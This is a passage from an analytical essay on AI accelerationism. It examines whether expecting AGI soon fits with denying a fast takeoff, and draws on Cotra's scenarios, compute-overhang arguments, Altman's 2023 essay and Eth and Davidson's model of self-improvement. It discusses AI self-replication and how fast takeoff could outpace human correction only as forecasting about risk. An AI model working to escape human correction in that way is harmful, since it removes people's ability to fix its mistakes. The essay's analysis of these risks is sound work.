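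Horowitz said this is a good outcome given enough time, because the world ends up with stronger encryption. If AI breaks the old systems before the new ones are in place, the outcome is very bad. The eight companies are among the most capable in the world and had warning, but they still expect to need several months. Smaller banks and hospitals will probably take longer. Horowitz suspected there were more cases like this one.

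In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈*, Horowitz also said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told him DeepMind was first with the idea of recursive self-improvement but stepped back from it because existing methods were already producing so much value. Horowitz thought this made sense, but he saw coordination as the obstacle, because no company can stop alone and all the leading ones would have to act together. This is an odd argument to hear from Horowitz, whose firm has done so much to defend competition. Beff and Andreessen value competition because it makes firms respond quickly to what customers want, while Horowitz describes firms that may all prefer to go slower but can't, because each has to respond to the others.

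虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman still wanted to make AI safer through trial and error, by releasing it, reporting incidents and correcting faults. He pointed to ChatGPT's billion users as evidence that this works. That is good evidence about chatbots, because people have mostly been able to survive their mistakes and complain about them, but the same may not be true of an AI that is redesigning itself.

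In the same interview, Altman admitted that he had overestimated how fast AI would change the world. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to disrupt the software industry quickly. Three years later, he thought he had underestimated inertia. Companies take a long time to change how they buy things and organise work, and Altman still copies and pastes between emails, as he has for twenty years, although OpenAI's agent, Codex, could do it for him.

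These remarks from August may seem hard to square with the eve of the singularity in December. They concern different things. In August he was talking about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and in December mainly about what AI is able to do. An office can take ten years to change its habits while the AI that it isn't using becomes superhuman. Slow diffusion gives the office time to adjust, but it does little to slow down an AI company that uses its own models to build the next ones. (Altman has changed his mind about speed in other ways, too. In 2023 he argued that getting to AGI sooner would make the takeoff slower.)

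### Those who expect neither

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, avoided the tension because he expected neither AGI soon nor a fast takeoff. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said human-level AI was at least a decade away and probably much further. He expected steady progress, not a single event in which somebody discovers a secret and switches on a machine. He has also argued against regulating AI research, and has compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which engineers did through decades of refinement.

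LeCun's position is coherent, since engineers will have decades to work if his forecast is right. But his case loses urgency, because cures that are decades away are a weaker argument against a six-month delay. His position also depends heavily on a forecast from before 2026, when AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Altman said that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had predicted at the start of the year where the models would be by the end of it.

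David Sacks denied only part of the picture when he wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff had turned out wrong.

A more recent example is Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work. He debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

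But Erdil only partly escapes the tension. He gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, which is far from denying that one could happen. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. The two agreed that this difference was not very important and that civilisation needs a sensible plan in either case. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought.

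The table lists each speaker's answers. "Not stated" means that the text or interview gives no answer, not that the speaker predicts slow change.

| Speaker | How soon? | How fast afterwards? | Will mistakes stay correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beff, 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, through markets, given enough time |
| Andreessen, 2023 | "Poised" for takeoff, no date | Small steps at no stated rate | Yes, through market discipline |
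| Verdon, 2023 | Not stated | No sudden jump at human level | Yes, because buyers and firms are cautious |
| LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI in a decade or much more | Gradually | Yes, through engineering |
| Altman, 2026 | AGI "very close" | Too fast to predict 2029 | Often, but he is not confident about full self-improvement |
| Horowitz, 2026 | Not stated | Fast enough to worry him | Less reliably than in the past |
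| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation around 2040 | 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Not stated, but he wants a plan |

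## Can one consistently expect AGI soon and deny a fast takeoff?

Yes. In the twenty-year climb, AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence takes until 2048. Accelerationists get into difficulty when they also promise large benefits soon. In its fullest form, their position makes three claims:

1. AGI is near.
2. Its benefits will be vast, and people will get them promptly, within a few years of its arrival.
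3. Change will always be slow enough for people to correct mistakes.

Few accelerationists commit themselves to all three in so many words. Andreessen, for one, gives no date for AGI.

Any two of these claims can be true together. AGI could arrive soon and bring vast benefits promptly, as in a one-year climb where the AI does what people want and cures most diseases by 2030, but people would have little time to fix anything that went wrong. AGI could also arrive soon and be followed by slow change, as in the twenty-year climb, but then most of the cures would come late. If AGI were decades away, vast and prompt benefits could still leave time for correction, because by 2060 hospitals and regulators might have had thirty years of practice with weaker AI and learned to catch its faults within days.

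All three could even be true together. Perhaps AI will be brilliant at medicine and mediocre at anything that might become hard to control, or perhaps it will speed up the repair of mistakes as much as it speeds up everything else. But anyone who expects this needs an argument for it. The usual reasons to expect vast benefits soon are that AI will do the work of millions of researchers and that firms will quickly use the results. Both are also reasons to expect change to come faster than courts, legislatures and perhaps markets can adapt.

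### Cotra's diagnosis

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks many people escape this difficulty by expecting AGI to change very little. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that a decade ago, arguments about extinction from AI were often about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Today even people who doubt the danger often expect AGI within ten years or five. (For some, she jokes, the wait is "negative two months", because they think it has already arrived.)

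They still disagree with safety advocates about the danger, and Cotra thinks this disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines". In the essay, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence on 12 February 2026, she suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the world, which amounts to expecting a very slow takeoff.

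Cotra encountered this combination of views in 2024, on a New York panel of about ten people, most of them venture capitalists and technologists. She told 80,000 Hours in an October 2025 interview that the moderator asked whether AGI, which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven panelists said yes. He later asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, and eight said yes. Cotra did not say yes to either question, so if the panel had exactly ten members, at least six of the other nine must have said yes to both.

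One can defend both answers. Half of the ten years would come before AGI, and comparative advantage might keep people in work afterwards, if only at low wages. But when Cotra pressed some of the panellists, they retreated to a milder idea of AGI and said that it more or less exists already, instead of making these arguments.

One panel is weak evidence of how common the combination is, especially since Cotra was recalling it a year later. Differing views on takeoff speed also don't explain every disagreement about risk. When Erdil debated Kokotajlo, Patel noted that they also differed over how well future AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Someone who finds this very reassuring can expect a fast takeoff and not worry much about it.

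### Years of progress per year

"AGI" and "superintelligence" are loosely defined, so Cotra prefers to measure the speed of a takeoff by how fast physical technology improves. She defines one year of progress as the average amount by which people have improved computer hardware, batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft each year over the last 20 years or so. Then she supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress each calendar year after that would bring.

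For example, suppose batteries of a given weight have been storing 5% more energy each year. If ten years of progress were made every calendar year, they would store 63% more each year. After five years they would hold about eleven times as much, unless they reached a physical limit first.

Cotra describes three scenarios for the years after 2028. In the classic *fast takeoff*, AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, so her curve stays nearly flat. Then it shoots up, because the new AI needs only days, weeks or months to invent things that would have taken people centuries, such as spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. The AI's thinking ability would rise quickly but smoothly over the same period. People outside the AI companies would therefore experience a sudden jump that people inside had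 seen coming.

In the *slow takeoff*, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but better software is not enough. AI has to take over physical work too, including running the factories that make its chips. This is more gradual, and people see AI's effects in the physical world before it can do all of science. But getting from automated science to an unrecognisable world still takes only a few years.

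Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect *no takeoff*. In this picture, AI makes research modestly faster, or just stops it from slowing down. The richest economies keep growing at about 2% a year, or perhaps 2.5%, for a while longer.

To expect an ordinary future, an accelerationist has to reject both the fast and the slow takeoff, though rejecting the fast one may feel like enough. Even in a slow takeoff, people have only a few years to get used to more change than their ancestors saw in centuries.

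People who reject a fast takeoff can cite the last 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% even as electricity, radio, washing machines and computers spread. Each invention looked as if it would speed growth up, but turned out to help sustain the existing rate. People who expect a takeoff look back 10,000 years. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra put growth in 3000 BC at perhaps 0.1% a year, so 2% is already about twenty times as fast. On this view, growth sped up because more people had more ideas, and better ideas about farming fed more people. AI and robots that could build more AI and robots would start a similar loop, without having to wait for children to grow up.

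People who expect no takeoff accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from well below 1% to about 2%, so growth has sped up a lot at least once. They often point out, though, that nobody has good economic statistics for 3000 BC. After years of discussion, some people still think AI will add 0.3 percentage points to growth, while others think the economy will at some point grow by 1,000% a year or more.

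### A modest "AGI"

The easiest way to reconcile the three claims is to set a low bar for "AGI". Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately use a weak definition, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2036. One thinks that AGI arrived in 2026, so she expects a ten-year takeoff. The other reserves the term for AI that can replace the best experts at everything, which he expects in 2034, so he expects a two-year takeoff. Despite their different definitions, they may expect all the same events between now and 2036.

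OpenAI's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves a lot of room for argument. In January 2026, in another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone that is harder to weaken. AIs would reach it if they could keep the power on, build chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thought this more likely than not within ten years, and expected many people who say AGI is already here to find her forecast crazy.

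A modest AGI leaves plenty of time to correct mistakes, but its benefits are smaller. If AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.5%, then after 25 years the economy is about 13% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is worth having, but well short of the "unimagined heights" in Andreessen's manifesto. Delay also does less harm. If the extra growth starts six months late, the economy ends up about 0.25% smaller, which for the whole world is a few hundred billion dollars a year. An accelerationist can fairly object to that loss, but that is very different from calling delay a form of murder.

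### Powerful AI that spreads slowly

An accelerationist can instead expect very capable AI and slow diffusion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology*. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their forecast that AI's transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". Part of the argument is that AI has to learn from failures in real use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars as an example. Developers must wait while the cars collect experience on real roads, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

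According to Cotra, the reasonable accelerationists she meets tend to expect AI to diffuse slowly. They think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to arrive by default, and they would like to cut some red tape to make it 35. Safety advocates expect AI to overturn society within perhaps one or five years, and would like to stretch that to ten. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the two camps might therefore want about the same speed, even though they push in opposite directions.

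This is probably the most coherent version of accelerationism, but it gives up the promise of quick benefits. If they take 35 years to arrive, someone who is 50 today will be 85. This view also weakens the case against regulating AI companies specifically. If hospitals, building permits and old habits are what hold AI back, then a 90-day review of a new model delays the benefits very little, because those obstacles would have delayed them anyway. An accelerationist who believes this should mostly campaign on clinical trials and planning rules.

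Diffusion might also be quick within the AI industry, where it matters most. In her January post, Cotra doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the use of AI there by more than a couple of years. The industry has few regulators and likes new technology, and an AI company whose suppliers were slow to automate could enter their business itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that AI will begin a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting models would be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

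The evidence from late 2026 favours Cotra on this point. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration may not compound, and this evidence doesn't show that hospitals will change any faster. But the slow pace of change in hospitals is no longer much reason to expect slow progress at Anthropic.

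### A takeoff that lasts years

Somebody who wants the benefits sooner can accept something like Cotra's slow takeoff. Physical constraints give some grounds for expecting a takeoff to last years instead of weeks. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine robots that can do most manual work. Billions of people do such work, so demand for the robots would be almost unlimited, but somebody would still have to build the factories and find the parts.

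Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it quite plausible that AI will far surpass human experts soon after it automates AI research. Epoch AI is less sure that such AI would produce spacecraft and nanotechnology within a couple of years. People have thought hard about how good AI might get but have barely considered how difficult particular inventions are. A nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder to make than an axe, however clever the maker. Epoch AI therefore wants researchers to pick an invention, assume a workforce of AIs with stated abilities, and estimate how long they would need to make it.

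The only public example it gives suggests that takeoff could be fast. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. This is only one design for one technology, and others may be far harder. For now, a takeoff of several years is a reasonable but uncertain guess.

Reconciling the two claims this way leaves less time to correct mistakes. If technology advances by ten years' worth of progress each calendar year, it advances by forty years' worth while a law that takes four years to pass is being made. Cotra sees such speeds as a reason to slow AI down, because she would like people to have a year or two with the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. An accelerationist who adopts this forecast therefore agrees with many safety advocates about what is coming, and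 needs a reason other than the forecast to oppose slowing down.

### Fast but smooth growth

Andreessen's line about change on the margin suggests that accelerationists could also resolve the tension by accepting very fast growth and denying only that it will come in jumps. All the benefits would then still arrive, and arrive soonest, but there would be even less time to correct mistakes than in a takeoff lasting several years.

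Smooth growth has some value because it gives warning. If AI has been getting twice as capable every month, one can predict fairly well that it will be four times as capable in two months, but still not be ready for it. The warning also comes first to those who can see how fast AI is improving. In Cotra's fast picture, those are the AI companies, while everybody else sees a physical world that has hardly changed. An accelerationist who relies on smooth growth therefore has good reason to want AI companies to publish how fast they are progressing.

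### A thousand times more energy

Andreessen hopes to multiply everyone's energy use by 1,000. The faster that happens, the less time there is to correct mistakes. Growth of 30% a year falls between slow growth and annual doubling, and Epoch AI notes that people often argue advanced AI could make the whole economy grow at that rate.

| Annual growth in energy use | Time to reach 1,000 times | Energy use after ten years |
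|---|---|---|
| 3% | 234 years | 1.3 times today's |
| 30% | 26 years | 14 times today's |
| 100% | 10 years | 1,024 times today's |

If energy use grew 3% a year, people would have ample time to notice and repair mistakes, but they would not reach the thousandfold increase until around 2260, when everyone now alive will be dead. At 30%, someone who is 40 today could enjoy the result at 66. But planning and building one long power line in the United States can take ten years, and energy use would grow fourteenfold in that time. If it doubled every year, the full thousandfold increase would be complete by the time the line was ready. Binder's solar power could grow even faster. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow a thousandfold in about 40 weeks.

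An accelerationist would reply that power lines should not take ten years, and would often be right. But planning is slow partly because it gives engineers and neighbours time to point out mistakes. The faster Andreessen wants his energy, the more of that time he has to cut along with the pure waste.

A modest AGI would probably not be enough for this hope at any growth rate. If everyone used 1,000 times as much energy as an American does now, the total would equal about two-fifths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, so people would have to use most of it off Earth.

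### What accelerationists can reply

They can drop the claim that the benefits will arrive promptly, since benefits can arrive gradually and still be enormous. At 2% a year, an economy grows nearly twentyfold in 150 years, although no single year feels like a takeoff. Even an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make people about 63% richer after a century than they would otherwise be. This is a respectable reason to want AI, and to want it somewhat sooner, but a weaker reason to refuse a few months of testing.

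They can also say that correction, like change, happens in small steps. A firm that updates its software every month doesn't have to wait for a new law. If its AI doubles in capability every year, the system changes by only about 6% between updates, so each repair can be small and the repairs add up. This is a good answer to anyone who judges the speed of correction only by legislatures. But it covers only faults that the firm can see and wants to fix, which excludes most harm to bystanders.

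Some safety advocates readily admit that delay does harm. Cotra and Piper, in *The costs of caution*, write that progress driven by AI could save countless lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, and building it six months later delayed the cures by six months, three million more people would die. But Cotra and Piper also point out that hopes and fears about AI rest on the same belief, that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans can and much more. An accelerationist who counts those three million lives is assuming a very powerful AI, and can't then assume a modest one when discussing risk.

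Some accelerationists may even come to favour a slower pace because they think it will lead to faster progress overall. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts the military saying that slow is smooth and smooth is fast, meaning that people who rush tend to make mistakes and lose more time than they saved. Nuclear power is a possible precedent. Andreessen regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear plants that President Nixon wanted by 2000, and he blames bad ideas. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also hurt the industry, although orders for new reactors had been falling for years before it. If one bad accident could set AI back by decades, a few extra months of testing might get Andreessen what he wants sooner.

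## Could reaching AGI sooner make the change that follows slower?

Rao thinks going slower now could bring the benefits sooner. In 2023 Altman argued nearly the opposite, that reaching AGI sooner would make the change after it slower. If he was right, hurrying would give people more time to correct mistakes, and accelerationists would have much less to explain.

Altman made the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from February 2023. He defines AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and sorts futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He writes that many people at OpenAI think a short timeline with a slow takeoff is the safest combination. The twenty-year climb fits that description, while the late explosion has a long timeline and a fast takeoff. A slow takeoff gives people more time to learn from experience how to make AI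 safe and how to adapt to it. He thinks a short timeline makes a slow takeoff more likely, because there is less of a "compute overhang" and developers will find it easier to coordinate.

### Less computing power to spare

An overhang is a stock of spare resources, such as idle computing power, that a new AI system could use immediately. Suppose running one AGI takes one unit of computing power. If AGI arrives when the world has 100 units, people can run at most 100 copies, about the staff of a small research institute. If it arrives when the world has 100,000 units, they can run up to 100,000 copies on the first day.

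The first world may also reach 100,000 copies, but the chips to run them have to be built first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, going from 100 copies to 100,000 would take nearly nine years. People could see what 200 copies do before having to deal with 2,000.

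A long delay could therefore be dangerous if chips kept improving. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy* (2024) imagines a world where investors ignore AI for twenty years while the price of computing power halves every two or three. Computing power ends up 256 times cheaper, so a project that would have cost $7 trillion costs $27 billion. Someone would eventually try it, and AI could go from primitive to extremely powerful in one step. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a similar danger among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire.

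A milder version of this has already happened. Before ChatGPT came out, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. The AI boom could grow quickly because so much of what it needed already existed. This is good evidence that overhangs speed up change, but it is awkward for Altman because it suggests a large overhang already existed when he wrote his essay.

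### Trading time now for time later

Altman made the argument in one sentence. Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to work out the reasoning behind it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and were not fully persuaded, but they found the case stronger than they had expected.

They first claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps. Safety work can keep pace with it, partly because researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. They then argue that such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Besides the overhang, they point to the small number of leading AI companies in 2023. All were Western, most took the risks seriously, and training needed so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, some of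 them Chinese, and they might be less careful.

Even if all this is right, reaching AGI sooner leaves people less time to prepare. So Hadshar and Lintz also need to show that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. They argue that safety researchers learn most from very powerful systems, that governments tend to regulate things only once they exist, and that people adapt to AI by living with it. Finally, their argument requires that people can get through this kind of takeoff safely, which depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend. They say this is the part they understand least.

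People who argue that reaching AGI sooner would make the takeoff slower concede that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better still, because it would give people just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. Their case for haste depends on the claim that this combination is hard to get and that waiting tends to lead to a fast takeoff instead.

Whether a slower takeoff makes up for reaching AGI sooner depends on how valuable time during takeoff is for safety research, compared with time before it. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which he thought was something of an overreaction. Suppose that AI companies really had brought superintelligence twelve years closer. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed that time during takeoff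 is ten times as valuable for safety research as time before it. In that case, the takeoff would have to last about 14 months longer to make up for the lost twelve years. If it is only twice as valuable, the takeoff would have to last six years longer.

Alexander doubts that extra time later is worth so much more than time now. Safety researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing AI, and one said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. He also points out that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one model, wait for people to adapt, and then release the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch another chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

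### Building more chips

Speeding up progress does not generally make takeoff slower. In the discussion of Altman's chip plans, another commenter offers two thought experiments. If the next century of technical and economic progress all happened tonight, extremely powerful AGI would exist tomorrow, which is about as fast as a takeoff can be. If everybody on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, takeoff would come twenty years later and be exactly as fast.

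Whether reaching AGI sooner makes takeoff slower depends on which inputs people speed up. If a shortage of chips is going to hold AI back during takeoff, someone who wants a slow takeoff can speed up other inputs but should not speed up chip production. Altman has done the opposite. In February 2024, a year after his essay, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy* drew attention to a Wall Street Journal report that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. This would probably bring AGI sooner, but AGI would also have many more chips to run on when it arrived.

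Altman's defenders in the comments replied that chips are dangerous only if they pile up unused. If every new chip is used immediately, developers get steady feedback as AI grows, and no spare chips are left to power a sudden jump. They have a point about training, since a company that always trains the largest model it can will meet each new danger in a slightly weaker form first. But companies can also reassign chips that are already in use. A company with 100,000 chips answering customers' questions could switch a tenth of them to running automated AI researchers much sooner than it could build 10,000 new ones.

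According to Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, eight large companies were expected to invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. A later update to the chip-ambitions post adds that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals that year. If the value of OpenAI's computing stock had grown 2.2-fold a year since Altman's essay, it would now be about twenty times as large, so a company that could have run 100 copies of an AGI in early 2023 could run 2,000 today, even if chips had become no cheaper. If there was an advantage in reaching AGI while computing power was scarce, much of it has gone.

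The build-out does have limits. In *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*, Tangermann describes the company's difficulties in building as many data centers as it planned. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to build time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Such delays would also slow an AGI's access to more hardware, but they would not stop it from making better use of the hardware it had.

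### Less of one overhang, more of another

Alexander reconstructs a version of the argument that concerns undiscovered improvements to algorithms rather than unused computing power. Suppose people can cope with an AI with an IQ of 200 but not one with an IQ of 1,000, and so want as long as possible between the two. If human researchers have already found most of the easy improvements, the weaker AI will need much bigger computers to get any further, and those take a long time to build and are hard to hide. If researchers haven't found them, the AI may do so itself and reach 1,000 before anyone notices.

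The two versions can conflict. Suppose AGI takes either $1 billion worth of chips with excellent software or $10 billion worth with software a tenth as efficient. A company that spends the $10 billion gets AGI sooner, but it then has ten times as many chips, and its AIs can still find the tenfold improvement in software. Once they do, the company gets ten times as much work from the chips it already has.

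*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple calculation to examine whether reaching AGI sooner would make the change that follows slower. Its author had expected early investment to slow the takeoff, but came to the opposite view.

The model adds the logarithms of three quantities: how much developers spend, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much capability they get from each unit of computing. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level, so developers who get there with more spending must have made less progress on hardware or software. They can shrink one overhang, the room left for growth, only by leaving more of another. The software overhang is the largest of the three, and AIs use it up fastest.

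Spending more on training an AI also lets a company run more copies of it afterwards, because the same supercomputer can do both. In the model, spending 100 times as much on training allows ten times as many copies. The copies hinder each other somewhat, so research goes only about three times as fast.

The author then compared a baseline with a case where developers use up their room to spend three times as fast before takeoff. The model measures the peak speed of takeoff in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, per year:

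| | Baseline | Faster spending |
|---|---|---|
| Without the effect of extra copies | 25.5 | 28 |
| With it | 24 | 52 |

These figures are not reliable forecasts. Twenty-four tenfold increases in a year is implausibly large, the author chose several inputs more or less arbitrarily (partly so that takeoff would begin around 2040), and the whole post took 33 hours. The direction of the effect is more informative. Shortening timelines by investing more probably makes takeoff faster, and takeoff also sped up when the author raised investment in Davidson's much more detailed model.

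The exception is if companies were going to spend as much as they could before takeoff anyway. Spending some of it earlier then doesn't change takeoff speed, and it gives people longer to study capable models. A commenter also objected that the model treats the room for more spending as fixed, although it doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. Spending quickly gives it less time to grow. This is probably the best defence of Altman's argument, but it works for a company that makes early use of chips that would exist anyway, and much less well for one that pays for new factories.

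The model gives more support to another sort of accelerationist. It suggests that working on better algorithms could slow the takeoff, and that a strong open-source community might help, because most of its members can't afford giant computers and have to rely on better algorithms instead. That would suit Verdon, who doesn't want a few companies to control AI. Working on algorithms is an odd recommendation for a safety advocate, though, since better algorithms also bring AGI closer.

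The model's author still thinks that takeoff could be slower in worlds where AGI comes early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects it to be faster in those worlds, and simulations by AI Futures Project give the same result. One reason the paper gives is that if each improvement in AI is difficult, AGI will arrive later and progress will also be slower afterwards. This does not mean that delaying AGI would slow the takeoff, because a delay would not itself make the improvements harder.

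### Coordination

The claim about coordination has been more accurate as a forecast of who would be in the race. One of the two people who made estimates for Forethought gave the United States a 95% chance of winning the race to AGI if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 80% if that takes until 2035, and 50% if it takes until 2045. On these estimates, an early AGI is more likely to come from companies that answer to the same government.

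But those companies still have to cooperate. A commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* was willing to believe that short timelines could help with coordination if somebody was really trying to coordinate, but thought ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and intensified the race. Alexander similarly objected that OpenAI's lead in language models lasted only a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, so its haste had moved everybody forward together. The plan also needs the companies that are racing now to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest. Nearly four years after the essay, Altman was still trying to get them to agree on limits to self-improving AI.

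### What OpenAI argues now

Altman no longer seems to expect the slow takeoff he had argued for. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as calling it stressful and "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". His 2023 essay allowed for this, predicting that even a transition that began slowly would probably be quick in its final stages.

In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's June plan, Altman and Pachocki (2026) do not use the overhang argument. They expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They also want AI to be abundant, which would be hard with scarce computing power. They look to an international organisation to provide time to adapt, since it could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company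 now expects AGI to arrive through continuous progress, but progress in the one-year climb is also continuous.

Bostrom makes a different case for haste, which doesn't require a naturally slow takeoff. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that it is often best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system, and to stay fairly fast for about another year. In some of his scenarios, it is worth hurrying to reach that period sooner. The time for correcting mistakes comes from the deliberate pause, so somebody has to be able to call one and make competitors respect it. Bostrom warns that nobody has full control over the timing, and that a pause done badly could do more harm than good.

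## If AI helps to build better AI, does a fast takeoff follow?

A fast takeoff is only one possible result of recursive self-improvement. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, then used computers built with those chips to design the next ones. The chips improved enormously but at a fairly steady pace, because each improvement was harder to find than the last, even with better tools. An accelerationist can therefore accept that AI is helping to build better AI and still deny that a fast takeoff will follow. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the amount of research AIs can do grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining research.

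### The feedback loop, step by step

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) model what happens when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether better software alone could make progress keep accelerating, which they call a software intelligence explosion. They count everything except the chips as software, including training methods and data.

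Their simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and if the research needed keeps growing by only half each time, the doublings keep getting shorter. Progress stays at the same pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, because there are also twice as many AIs to do it.

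Eth and Davidson sum this up in a number, r, which is how many times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. The rest is arithmetic:

1. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of the research total.
2. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before.
3. Twice as many AIs share the work, so it takes half of 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as long.

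If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. After a first doubling of six months, the second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8, and the whole infinite series fits into about 55 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. (In a simpler version of the model, software's percentage growth rate is proportional to its level raised to the power r − 1. The figures are then 87%, 46 months and 15%.)

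Real software can't double infinitely many times, because only so many different programs can run on a given set of chips and signals take time to cross them. As the improvements run out, r falls below 1 and eventually to 0. Verdon was therefore right to doubt that growth would reach infinity, but software could improve a great deal before it slows down. Nobody knows how much. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used close to 10<sup>26</sup>. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, that alone would be a hundredfold improvement, and people may be far from the limit.

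### Slow explosions and fast fizzles

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how long a takeoff lasts also depends on how fast software is improving when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubled about every six months when people did the research. They use one month as an illustrative doubling time after full automation, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones.

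Suppose that superintelligence takes 12 doublings of software after AGI, or a gain of about 4,000 times, and that r stays constant throughout.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Takeoff if the first doubling takes six months | Takeoff if it takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 18.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.4 years | 7 months |
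| 3 | 37% shorter | 16 months | Under 3 months |

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, there is an intelligence explosion, but the takeoff is slow, lasting more than three years. If r is 0.8 and the first doubling takes one week, there is no explosion, but the takeoff is over in less than nine months. So an accelerationist who shows that progress will slow down after AGI hasn't ruled out a fast takeoff. They also need to show that progress won't be very fast at first.

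### How large is r?

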